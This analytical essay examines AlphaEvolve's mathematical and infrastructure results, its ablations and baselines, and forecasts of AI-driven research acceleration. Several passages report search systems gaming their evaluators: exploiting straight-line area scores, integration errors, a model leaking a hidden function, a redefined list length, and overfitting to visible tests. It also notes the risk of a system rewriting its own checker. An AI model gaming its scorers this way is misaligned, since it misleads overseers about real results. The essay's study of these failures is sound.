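One of the 67 problems asks how few triangles a graph can have when it contains a given fraction of all possible edges. Mathematicians know the answer for every fraction, and these answers form a curve. AlphaEvolve had to propose 100 graphs that traced this curve. The evaluator plotted each graph as a point, joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area scored better. AlphaEvolve soon achieved an area smaller than the area under the true curve.

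The evaluator was wrong because parts of the curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. AlphaEvolve had placed its points where the lines cut off as much of the bulge as possible. Georgiev and colleagues replaced these lines with ones that could never pass below the curve, and AlphaEvolve then converged on the correct answer. They had caught the error because the score beat a proven optimum, but an open problem has no proven optimum to compare against, so a score that is slightly too good can be mistaken for a discovery.

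The first problem the team tried went wrong in a similar way. AlphaEvolve kept proposing functions so irregular that the evaluator's numerical integration gave impossibly high scores. In a later experiment, AlphaEvolve evolved programs to identify a hidden function by questioning a cheap language model that had access to it. The programs ended up phrasing questions so that the model revealed the function in its answer, and the best programs did this fastest.

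The outside mathematicians in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* had the same trouble. One found a program that had redefined the meaning of a list's length. Another said that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating".

An evaluator can score solutions correctly and still give the search too little information to improve them. One participant wanted to slice all the edges of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. If the score is only the number of cuts, every six-cut solution gets the same score, even if one is close to working with five. The participant and a member of the AlphaEvolve team decided to give partial credit to sets of cuts that miss some edges, with a penalty large enough that complete solutions would still score higher.

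DeepMind's experts had spent many months learning how to state problems in ways that suited the system. For kissing numbers, they asked for a program to search for the points instead of asking for the points themselves. DeepMind then put this experience into the instructions for an AI assistant. A user describes a problem in ordinary language, and the assistant drafts the problem statement, the initial program and the evaluator. Another AI agent looks for known loopholes before the run starts.

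This let mathematicians who rarely write code run their own experiments, and the group has published several papers from them. For a forecaster, the assistant may be the most important part of the study, because language models took over some of the work of writing evaluators. If they get good at it, the supply of evaluators could grow quickly. But the assistant relied on what people had learned from months of earlier attempts, its first drafts weren't always right, and new exploits still appeared during long runs. The participants could also ask the developers for help, and the study had no comparison group, so it's hard to tell how well they would have done with the assistant alone.

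### Turning an object into a theorem

A new arrangement of spheres proves by itself that such an arrangement exists. Many theorems make a claim about infinitely many cases, and a finite object can prove such a claim only with an argument that connects the object to the claim.

Nagda and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on MAX-4-CUT, the problem of dividing the nodes of a network into four groups so that as many links as possible run between different groups. Computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method that always gives the best division. They had already proved that it's just as hard to guarantee a division at least 98.83% as good as the best one. With AlphaEvolve's help, Nagda and colleagues proved the same for 98.7%, a slightly less demanding target.

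Proofs of this kind depend on a gadget, a small network that translates a piece of a problem already known to be hard into a piece of MAX-4-CUT. People had worked out the general argument that turns any suitable gadget into a theorem about all networks, a step Nagda and colleagues call lifting. AlphaEvolve only had to find a better gadget, and a computer could check and score each candidate. The gadget it found has 19 nodes, and some of its links weigh 1,429 times as much as others.

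Checking such large gadgets takes a lot of computation. AlphaEvolve also rewrote the checking program to run about 10,000 times faster, which let the search explore bigger gadgets. The exploits in other experiments show why it could be dangerous for a system to rewrite its own evaluator. Nagda and colleagues addressed this risk by checking the final gadgets with the original, slow program.

They also used AlphaEvolve to study how hard certain properties of random networks are to certify. Earlier computer searches had found useful examples with up to 10 nodes, and AlphaEvolve found examples with as many as 163. These examples and a new algorithm that didn't come from AI nearly settled the question, leaving a gap only beyond the second decimal place.

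Proofs in complexity theory often rely on a finite object that could be improved, so there are probably more results of this kind to find. Each one depends on someone having already built the argument that uses the object. AlphaEvolve did contribute to the MAX-4-CUT theorem, but a forecast that AI will prove such theorems on its own needs evidence that AI can also produce the surrounding argument.

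### What produced the gains inside the system?

AlphaEvolve proposed and tested ideas mostly by itself. The gains could have come from the base model, the evolutionary search, the information in the prompt or the way people had set up the problem. The source matters for a forecast because gains from the base model should grow as base models improve, but gains from a good evaluator depend on the supply of good evaluators. A better base model would increase that supply only if it could write good evaluators itself.

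Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and kissing numbers. For matrix multiplication, they compared the full system with five weaker versions:

- The model saw the same initial program every time, so nothing evolved.
- The prompt contained no background on the problem.
- The system could not evolve its own prompts.
- The system could change only one function instead of the whole file.
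- A single small base model replaced the mixture of large and small ones.

For kissing numbers, the researchers tried only the first two ablations. They ran each version three times from different random starting points and averaged the results over several targets. The full system did best on both tasks, and they conclude that each component made a significant difference. They published the results as curves without a table of final scores, so the ablations are better evidence that every part helped than of how much each contributed.

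Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong base model with one that cost about 15 times less per unit of input text and 30 times less per unit of output. On a fairly easy problem, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still cheaper overall, and it beat the published record for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. This suggests that a better base model reduces the number of calls needed on easy problems and makes new results possible on hard ones, which is good evidence for expecting progress as models improve.

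They also found that using only the strongest models sometimes gave worse results than adding some calls to cheaper ones. They attribute this to the variety that weaker models add, even though those models have worse ideas on average.

Ablations can't show whether a much simpler design would have done as well. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) tested two simple designs. The first asks a language model for many separate programs and keeps the best. The second asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Unlike evolutionary search, neither design favours high-scoring programs when it builds the next prompt.

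AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so Gideoni and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same type, for the main comparison. They took nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper and gave each method Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem. Asking for separate programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems, and working in batches did so on six. The batch method also tied AlphaEvolve's published result on two problems and beat it slightly on two others.

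The kissing problem in eleven dimensions was a clear exception. Both simple methods found arrangements of 438 spheres and ShinkaEvolve found one of 402, while AlphaEvolve had reached 593. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so the gap doesn't measure the value of evolution alone. But it suggests that a few dollars' worth of sampling can't replace a long search on some problems.

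There are other reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Their simple methods also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer model than the Gemini 2.0 models in the original AlphaEvolve. If a newer model can match some of AlphaEvolve's records with such simple methods, that is further evidence that the base model matters a lot.

Their experiments also show the effect of human input. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for packing circles into a square includes expert advice on where to place large and small circles. With that prompt, it reached the best result from its own earlier paper in all three runs, and with a minimal prompt it did so in one of three. The sample is small, but the results agree with what Georgiev and colleagues found about hints.

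A better formulation had an even larger effect. One of the nine problems asks how close to zero a function and its Fourier transform can both stop taking negative values. AlphaEvolve had improved the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all the methods Gideoni and colleagues tested also reached 0.3521. They then changed the formulation so that it was easier to optimise and covered a larger class of functions. With the same $20, all the methods reached 0.3482, a further gain almost 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

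Georgiev and colleagues had already seen this on the same problem. When they had AlphaEvolve describe its functions with a different family of polynomials, it reached a bound of about 0.3216, which was still worse than the 0.3102 that mathematicians had announced in unpublished work. In both studies, people chose the new formulation, and the search could do no better than that formulation allowed.

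In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve, on 16 tasks from mathematics and programming contests, and used a language model to classify every change the systems made to a program. The systems most often adjusted a numerical setting. The changes most likely to raise the score were adding an outside software library, making the program more efficient and altering its basic structure. The classifier agreed well with human labels overall but was poor at recognising outside libraries, so the finding about libraries is less certain.

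Much of the search was wasted. About 30% of the lines of code the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier in the same run. Each run had 100 rounds, but the best program was typically only six changes away from the starting program in mathematics and four in the programming contests. Most of the other rounds produced changes that did not contribute to the best program.

The contest problems also had hidden tests, which weren't available to the systems during the search. Pelleriti and colleagues found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, meaning that their programs improved on the visible tests without a matching improvement on the hidden ones. On one problem, the visible score of ShinkaEvolve's program went up while its hidden result fell by 1,610 rating points. More search can make this worse, because it gives a system more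 chances to find a program that raises the evaluator's score without being any better at the task.

In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found very little gain from search alone on a chemistry problem. They used an open-source reproduction of AlphaEvolve to try to improve a program that predicts the properties of molecules. Over 100 rounds, the score rose only from 0.791 to 0.797, and the best program came from the first generation of changes.

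They then built a system that searches the scientific literature and writes a short research proposal before changing the code. It reached 0.815 on the same problem. It could also debug its programs and edit several files at once, so the literature search may not account for all of the improvement. The result still suggests that the original search was no longer producing good ideas and that running it for longer would not have helped much. Reading papers is also one way for an AI system to find the kind of hint that Georgiev and colleagues supplied by hand.

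These experiments make it risky to assume that AlphaEvolve's loop will keep producing discoveries if it is given more computing power. There is a stronger case for expecting progress from better base models. Some of that progress would come from better proposals for problems that people have already set up. The rest would require models to learn to find useful background, choose a good formulation and write an evaluator that is hard to exploit, and there is less evidence for that so far.

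### Which of Davis's doubts have later results answered?

Ernest Davis, who had been sceptical about FunSearch, responded to AlphaEvolve less than three weeks after its announcement with *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (Davis 2025). He was impressed by the range of problems AlphaEvolve had handled and by its need for only thousands of samples, where FunSearch had needed millions. He had doubts about almost everything else, mostly about how the work was divided between people and the system.

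In the white paper, Novikov and colleagues describe using AlphaEvolve to rewrite part of a chip design in Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and to edit the intermediate code that a compiler produces. Davis saw no sign that AlphaEvolve had worked in any programming language except Python, but both of these uses involved other languages.

Davis also questioned the method for multiplying 4×4 matrices in 48 multiplications, because it used complex numbers. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three multiplications of real numbers, so the method could need anywhere from 50 to 144 multiplications for matrices of real numbers. The version without complex numbers, published in the same month as his comments, removed this objection. His other point still stands. Theorists already had methods with a much better exponent for very large matrices, although those methods are useless in practice.

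Davis complained that DeepMind had named only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record, out of more than 50 it tried. Without the failures, it is harder to know how much a success should change a forecast. Georgiev and colleagues largely fixed this by publishing all 67 of their problems, including ones they had tried only briefly. Davis also wanted to know how much human time, computing and trial and error each result had taken. Georgiev and colleagues give typical set-up times and the cost of some runs, but not a full account for every problem.

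Davis's question about how well AlphaEvolve works "out of the box" has only a partial answer. The few hours of set-up that Georgiev and colleagues report are encouraging, and so is the success of the 11 outside mathematicians. But those mathematicians ran about 200 experiments each on average, used an assistant that DeepMind had spent months preparing, and could ask the developers questions, so their success doesn't show that AlphaEvolve works well on the first attempt.

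He thought the word "scientific" in the white paper's title should have been "mathematical", since there was "zero evidence" that AlphaEvolve would be useful in other sciences. That was a fair description of the published results in June 2025. By May 2026, DeepMind was reporting uses in DNA sequencing and other fields outside mathematics, though these problems still had an evaluator. He also objected to calling AlphaEvolve an agent, because it does nothing beyond producing programs, but that is mostly a disagreement about the word.

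Davis's hardest question was whether the mathematical results were important. He compared AlphaEvolve's 593 spheres with the earlier record of 592, which takes up one paragraph of a 26-page paper on geometric symmetries. He stressed that he wasn't a mathematician, but the earlier work seemed to him more interesting and more likely to lead to further results.

The best reply comes from other problems in the later study. Besides his paper on Nikodym sets, Tao wrote one on the arithmetic Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how much information different combinations of two random numbers can carry. AlphaEvolve improved one known bound only in the eighth decimal place and another from 1.612 to 1.668. Georgiev and colleagues then had it solve hundreds of versions of the problem at once, and they noticed that the solutions looked like bell curves. This led them to a general lower bound. They guessed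 that a matching upper bound also held, and proved it with existing methods.

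## How much did AlphaEvolve speed up the making of its own model?

AlphaEvolve's best-documented effect on its own base model is a 1% cut in Gemini's training time. Based on recent estimates of how fast AI training is becoming more efficient, that equals one to eight days of ordinary progress. DeepMind published several larger-sounding figures alongside it, but most have little or nothing to do with training Gemini.

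### What Google measured

The 1% comes from the matrix-multiplication kernel. The matrices in a large model are too big for a chip's fastest memory, so the kernel cuts each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles. The tiles have to fit in that memory, but if they are too small, the chip spends too much time moving data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the design of the chip and what else the program keeps in memory. Engineers could spend months writing a rule for choosing the size, or they could have a program try out many sizes and repeat the search whenever the shapes changed.

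AlphaEvolve wrote a better rule for dividing up the kernel's work. Novikov and colleagues collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users at Google, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to work with and kept the other half for testing. The evaluator timed the kernel on real TPUs. Since the rule controls only how the work is divided, a bad one would make the kernel slow, but its results would still be correct.

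The kernel ran 23% faster on average than with the experts' rule. Novikov and colleagues don't report how it compared with the best tile sizes that an ordinary automatic search could find, so part of the 23% may have been available without a language model. They call the 1% the "corresponding" reduction in Gemini's overall training time, but don't say whether they timed whole training runs or calculated the figure from the kernel's share of the work.

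They give more detail about a second result, a 0.7% saving in Google's data centres. It concerns Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, and those processors are then stranded, because no new job can use them. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for choosing a machine. Let *c* be the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job would take, and *m* the share of its free memory. The machine's score is

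−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg prefers machines with higher scores. The two fractions at the end have their smallest total when *c* and *m* are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job would use up processors and memory at the same rate.

Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 10 processors and 40 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.2 and the score is −2.4. On a machine with 4 processors and 80 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.5, *m* is 0.1 and the score is −5.8. Putting the job on the second machine would leave 72 gigabytes of memory with only 2 processors to use it, so the first machine is the better choice.

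The evaluator was a simulator that used records of past workloads. Google then tested the formula on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't seen, deployed it throughout its data centres and measured the effect, which matched the simulator's results. The formula recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing resources, and by May 2025 it had been running for more than a year. This is the best-measured of the results, but Google's data centres do many things besides training Gemini, and Novikov and colleagues don't say how much of the recovered capacity, if any, went to AI research.

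The largest infrastructure speed-up in the white paper, 32%, is for the FlashAttention kernel, which carries out attention, the step in which a model computes how the parts of its input relate to one another. AlphaEvolve edited the code that Google's compiler produces, which engineers don't normally touch. The evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, and human experts confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. AlphaEvolve also achieved a 15% speed-up in the code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs.

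These figures are for one configuration of a model running on graphics processors. The changes make a trained model run faster but don't affect the time it takes to train one. Novikov and colleagues present them as something compilers could adopt in future, and don't report that Google has put them into use.

AlphaEvolve's change to a chip circuit is even harder to count as a speed-up. It removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in the part of the TPU that multiplies matrices, to save space and power. The chip's designers confirmed the new circuit was correct. But tools Google runs later in the design process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve. Novikov and colleagues give no figure for the space or power saved.

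DeepMind added several infrastructure results in its May 2026 review. AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification by 20% in Spanner, a Google database. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes to storage for each unit a user asks it to write. AlphaEvolve also suggested compiler changes that cut the storage space software takes up by nearly 9%, and it found better rules for deciding what to discard when a cache, a small and fast store of data, is full.

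These savings are useful, but none of them measures AI training. In the review, Novikov and colleagues give no new figure for Gemini's training time, although Google had used AlphaEvolve for another year by then. The later savings may have been small, or DeepMind may be keeping them private.

### Why a 23% faster kernel saves only 1%

Speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Suppose the kernel takes up a share *f* of training time and becomes *s* times as fast. Its time falls from *f* to *f*/*s*, so the share of training time saved is

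*f* − *f*/*s* = *f*(1 − 1/*s*).

For a 23% speed-up, *s* is 1.23. The kernel now takes 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of its former time, a saving of about 18.7%. If that saving amounts to 1% of all training time, *f* must be 0.01/0.187, or about 5.3%. The 1% is presumably rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, *f* was between about 2.7% and 8%.

Even cutting the kernel's running time to zero would save only about 5.3% of training time, so any large saving has to come from the rest. A second 23% speed-up of the same kernel would save about 0.8%, because the kernel would already be a smaller part of the total.

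If AlphaEvolve could make all of training 23% faster, it would save 18.7% of the time. The result for one kernel doesn't justify expecting this, because DeepMind chose that kernel deliberately. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* (2025), Novikov said the team looks for "critical pieces that can be accelerated" and that have as much impact as possible. The remaining pieces may be harder to speed up, or may matter less.

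The same formula applies to the attention kernel, but the white paper doesn't give the kernel's share of the model's running time. If that share were 20%, a 32% speed-up would save 0.2 × (1 − 1/1.32), or about 4.8%, of the running time.

### What 1% is worth in days

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. One way to judge AlphaEvolve's 1% saving is by how long this ordinary progress takes to match it.

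Suppose training efficiency grows by a factor *G* every year. After *t* days it has grown by a factor of *G*^(*t*/365). If AlphaEvolve saves a share *g* of training time, the same training run needs only 1 − *g* of the time it did before, so efficiency has grown by a factor of 1/(1 − *g*). Setting the two factors equal and taking logarithms gives

*t* = 365 × ln(1/(1 − *g*)) / ln(*G*).

With *G* = 3, a 1% saving is equivalent to 365 × 0.01005/1.0986, or about 3.3 days. Three is a common rough figure for *G*. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83 for training, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 from the falling price of running open models.

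More recent estimates vary widely. Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and found that the error bars on estimates for the first stage of training ran from about 1.1 to 300. The range is so wide because companies often don't publish how much computing power they used, and because models soon reach the top of the benchmarks that researchers would need for a long comparison. Ho's best guess for all stages of training is about 10, with an 80% chance that the true number is between 2 and 50, but he says this guess might change from day to day.

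Hans Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), got a much lower figure, 1.6. He used records from a public contest in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. They all use the same data and roughly the same size of model, so the figure leaves out progress from better data and from methods that only help in large models.

At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at how quickly the computing power needed to match an existing level of capability falls. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, works on the risks of advanced AI.)

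The table gives the value of the 1% at each of these rates, and of the 5.3% that Google would save if the kernel took no time.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Basis | Value of 1% | Value of 5.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | Gundlach, same data and model size | 7.8 days | 42 days |
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 5.3 days | 29 days |
| 3× | Common rough figure | 3.3 days | 18 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 1.6 days | 9 days |
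| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 0.9 days | 5 days |
| 60× | MIRI, catching up | 0.9 days | 5 days |

The faster ordinary progress is, the fewer days of progress a fixed saving is worth. Someone who believes that AI training becomes ten times as efficient every year should therefore be less impressed by the 1% saving than someone who believes it becomes twice as efficient. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the whole of training 23% faster, that would equal about 69 days of ordinary progress if efficiency triples every year, and 33 days if it grows tenfold.

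The 0.7% saving in the data centres adds little. Even if Google used all the recovered capacity to train Gemini, and it was as useful as a 0.7% cut in training time, it would be worth only another 2.3 days at threefold growth or 1.1 days at tenfold growth. Those assumptions are very generous, and the two savings together would still be worth less than a week.

There are two problems with using days of ordinary progress as a unit. The first is that they don't measure research time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the move to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Both help more in larger training runs, so some of what looks like steady progress from new ideas may come from companies building larger models. This finding relies on extrapolating from small experiments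 to runs about 100,000 times as large. If it is right, a saving worth three days of progress could have taken researchers much more or less than three days to find.

The other problem is that most estimates of *G* count the arithmetic operations needed to train a model, while AlphaEvolve's kernel performs the same operations in less time. For a company paying for chips by the hour, the two kinds of saving are equivalent, but they grow at different rates. In the contest that Gundlach studied, nearly all the progress came from using fewer operations. Running them faster contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026, or roughly 5% a year. At that rate, AlphaEvolve's 1% equals about 11 weeks of progress.

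Gundlach suggests that the contestants had little room to speed up operations because they started from highly optimised code. This may also explain why AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of Klarna's model but cut Gemini's training time by only 1%. Doubling the speed halves the training time, which is equivalent to about 230 days of threefold annual growth. Google's engineers had probably already found most of the easy savings in Gemini, while more may have remained in Klarna's code. If so, the results for other companies are a poor guide to how much AlphaEvolve can speed up its own development.

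According to Epoch AI, spending on computing was growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold a year at OpenAI in November 2026. At those rates, a company's spending rises by 1% about every two and a half to three and a half days. A 1% saving would still be worth having, even if it made no noticeable difference to when the company's next model came out. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and 1% of that is about $100 million, though only part of the spending goes on training.

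### Cheaper computing, engineers' time and better models

All these calculations measure savings in computing. People who cite AlphaEvolve as evidence of a speed-up often also mean that it saves engineers' time or leads to a better version of AlphaEvolve. A large gain in one of these three can come with a small gain in another.

The savings in engineers' time look much larger. AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to tune the kernel from months to days, and it took two days to do the work on cache rules in the 2026 review, which had previously taken people months. If a task goes from 90 days to three, it gets done 30 times as fast.

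But the formula for training time applies to working time too. If engineers who build Gemini spend 5% of their time on tasks like this, making those tasks 30 times as fast saves 0.05 × (1 − 1/30), or about 4.8% of their time. Making them infinitely fast would save 5%. The share of time spent on these tasks therefore matters far more than the size of the speed-up, and DeepMind hasn't published that share. The reports also compare months of human effort with days of machine time, and it isn't clear whether those days include writing an evaluator, collecting test cases and checking the result.

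AlphaEvolve may save time beyond the task itself. Search-based tuning interrupted researchers whenever they changed the shape of their matrices, and AlphaEvolve's rule works for new shapes without another search. New chips could also get efficient kernels sooner. But finishing the task earlier brings the next model forward only if someone was waiting for the result. If a team is waiting for a training run to finish, faster kernel work may free an engineer for something else without changing the release date.

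Other AI tools probably save engineers much more time than AlphaEvolve does, because they help with more kinds of work. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists a July 2026 analysis of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In that analysis, the share of working days on which contributors to Codex completed a very demanding piece of code rose from about 2% to about 8% in a year, which Epoch AI considers a sign of help from AI. This is better evidence of a broad saving in labour than a faster kernel is, but it concerns coding assistance and may not involve evolutionary program search.

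The 1% saved in training Gemini can improve the next version of AlphaEvolve only if Google uses it to make Gemini better, such as by training slightly longer or running a few more experiments. If Google uses the saving to finish training sooner or lower its bill, the resulting model is no better at proposing programs. AlphaEvolve does improve with a stronger base model, but nobody has measured how much 1% more computing power for Gemini would help it. The effect is probably too small to notice.

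This fits the white paper's description of the gains as "moderate" and the feedback loops as "on the order of months". If one turn of the loop takes six months and saves 1%, AlphaEvolve contributes a few days' worth of progress, compared with about 180 days' worth from ordinary progress. Later turns could save more, but we can't tell from the 2025 figures, which come from a single turn. Distillation could improve the base model more directly, but it was only a proposal at that point.

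Google's more recent evidence covers all its AI tools. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, finds that "there is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI is automating some components of the work while people remain involved. This is what one would expect if AlphaEvolve and similar tools had made some tasks many times faster without speeding up the rest. The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, by then the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article describes this as AI helping scientists to design, train, debug and improve its successors. The two statements may be compatible, because AI can give a lot of such help while people still set the overall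 pace.

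## Would such gains build on each other?

The 1% cut in Gemini's training time was a one-time saving. A training run that used to take 100 days now takes 99, and will until somebody finds another improvement. If AlphaEvolve found a further 1% every six months, the run would take about 82 days after ten years. That progress would be steady, and would accelerate only if each improvement made the next one larger or brought it sooner.

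Suppose a first saving of 1% makes possible another *k* times as large, which does the same in turn. If *k* is 0.5, the savings are 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their total never exceeds 2%. If *k* is 0.9, the total never exceeds 10%. Each saving is larger than the last only if *k* is greater than 1. A system can therefore keep improving itself forever without getting much better. DeepMind reported one round of this process in 2025, which isn't enough to estimate *k* for AlphaEvolve.

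### The returns parameter

Forecasters usually frame this question in terms of research effort. The returns parameter, *r*, is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Cumulative research effort is all the research done in the field so far, and software includes everything that makes AI better on the same chips, such as training methods, model designs and data. Doubling cumulative research effort makes software four times as efficient if *r* is 2, but only about 1.4 times as efficient if *r* is 0.5.

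Eth and Davidson (2025) explain the idea with an example in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research group Forethought. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes 18, the four AI researchers then running need four and a half months, so progress is slowing even though the workforce keeps growing.

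Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half. The time per doubling falls from two months to one and a half, and then to just over one. If this continued, efficiency would become infinite after eight months, so the pattern must break down before then. Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, but they see no reason why those limits should lie just above the level of human researchers.

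The general rule takes two steps. One doubling of efficiency requires 1/*r* doublings of cumulative research, so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. If AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers, which halves the time. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 30 days.

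| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | All five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 98 days | 296 days |
| 1 | The same | 30 days | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 19 days | 121 days |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 5 days | 73 days |

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. With *r* at 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient in under ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is roughly comparable to the current yearly rate from software and hardware together. Acceleration could also be hard to recognise in its early stages, because the fifth doubling comes only a month earlier with *r* at 1.2 than with *r* at 1.

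The formula assumes that ten researchers get as much done in a month as one researcher does in ten. In practice they would duplicate some of each other's work. If doubling the workforce made research only 41% faster, each doubling would take 1.16 times as long as the last at *r* = 0.7, and 0.94 times as long at *r* = 1.2. Both figures are closer to 1 than they would be without duplication, but progress would still fade below *r* = 1 and accelerate above it.

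### How large is *r*?

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* estimates the returns to R&D for several kinds of software. Its central estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of planning under constraints), 1.4 for computer vision, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. The figure for the whole US economy is only about 0.25 to 0.32.

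Epoch AI puts the most weight on chess because its chess data are by far the best. Developers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, test each proposed change and record how much stronger it makes the program, so Epoch AI could compare these gains with the number of tests over time. The chess estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so a value slightly above 1 remains possible. For the other fields, Epoch AI had only an average rate of progress and a count of the people publishing papers. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

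Chess programming is also the field most like AlphaEvolve's work, since a test scores every change. At *r* = 0.83, each doubling would take about 15% longer than the last, even if AI did all the work. This is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it counts against assuming that a fast, automatic evaluator is enough to make progress accelerate.

Eth and Davidson start from much the same numbers but reach a higher best guess for *r*, about 1 to 4. They argue that the estimates leave out methods that improve a model after its main training, and new abilities that don't show up as savings in computing power. They think each could raise *r* by up to a factor of two. Both adjustments are plausible, but neither comes from direct measurement. Epoch AI considers acceleration possible but doesn't think the data strongly support it.

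Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, try to estimate *r* for language models. When they use the number of published papers to measure research effort, their central estimate is above 1. They also try a second method, based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Let *g*ₛ be the yearly growth of software efficiency, *g*ₖ that of computing power and *g*ₗ that of staff, all as natural logarithms. If computing power has a weight of ε in research, then

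*r* = *g*ₛ / (ε*g*ₖ + (1 − ε)*g*ₗ).

They set *g*ₛ at 1.1 (efficiency triples every year), *g*ₖ at 1.3, *g*ₗ at 0.85 and ε at 0.67. The result is about 0.95, very close to the threshold, and it depends heavily on how fast training efficiency grows. Recent estimates of that growth range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

All these estimates use data from years when computing power grew quickly. Researchers use computing power to run experiments, so some of the progress that seems to come from adding researchers may have come from adding chips. The accelerating scenario multiplies the number of researchers but keeps the number of chips fixed.

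Ho and Whitfill assume that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research input, roughly its share of research spending. If the supply of chips is fixed, research output then grows as the cube root of the number of researchers, so doubling it takes eight times as many researchers. This divides *r* by three, which brings all their estimates below 1. The next table applies their method to different rates of growth in training efficiency, keeping their figures for staff and computing power.

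| Yearly growth in training efficiency | *r* | *r* with fixed chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6× | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3× | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| 10× | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 50× | 3.4 | 1.1 |

On these assumptions, training efficiency would have to grow about 32-fold a year for *r* to reach 1 with fixed chips. That is well above Ho's best guess of tenfold, though within his range of 2 to 50.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, every researcher could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. And a large AI workforce could think more carefully about each experiment, finding bugs before it starts and stopping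 it once the answer is clear.

But cheaper experiments help only if researchers don't need ever larger ones. Eth and Davidson concede in a footnote that once the best models are far bigger, researchers may not learn much from a test on a model the size of GPT-3. There is also evidence that the biggest past gains in efficiency were larger in bigger training runs, and researchers could miss such a gain in a small experiment.

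*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats how easily labour can replace computing power as a separate parameter, which could matter more than *r*. If every advance needs both thought and experiments, a fixed supply of chips eventually limits the pace, and no value of *r* can produce an explosion. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring that parameter directly by randomly assigning computing budgets to researchers and seeing how much each group discovers.

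AlphaEvolve needs a lot of computing power for its experiments. If scoring one candidate takes 100 compute-hours, scoring 5,000 takes 500,000 compute-hours, however quickly the base model proposes them. Running more copies of Gemini would produce more candidates, but testing them would still require computing power.

### When AI does only part of the research

The formula for *r* also assumes that AI does all the research. If a tenth of the work became instant and people did the rest at their usual speed, the research would take 90% as long, which is only about 11% faster. The speed would double if half the work became instant and increase tenfold if 90% did.

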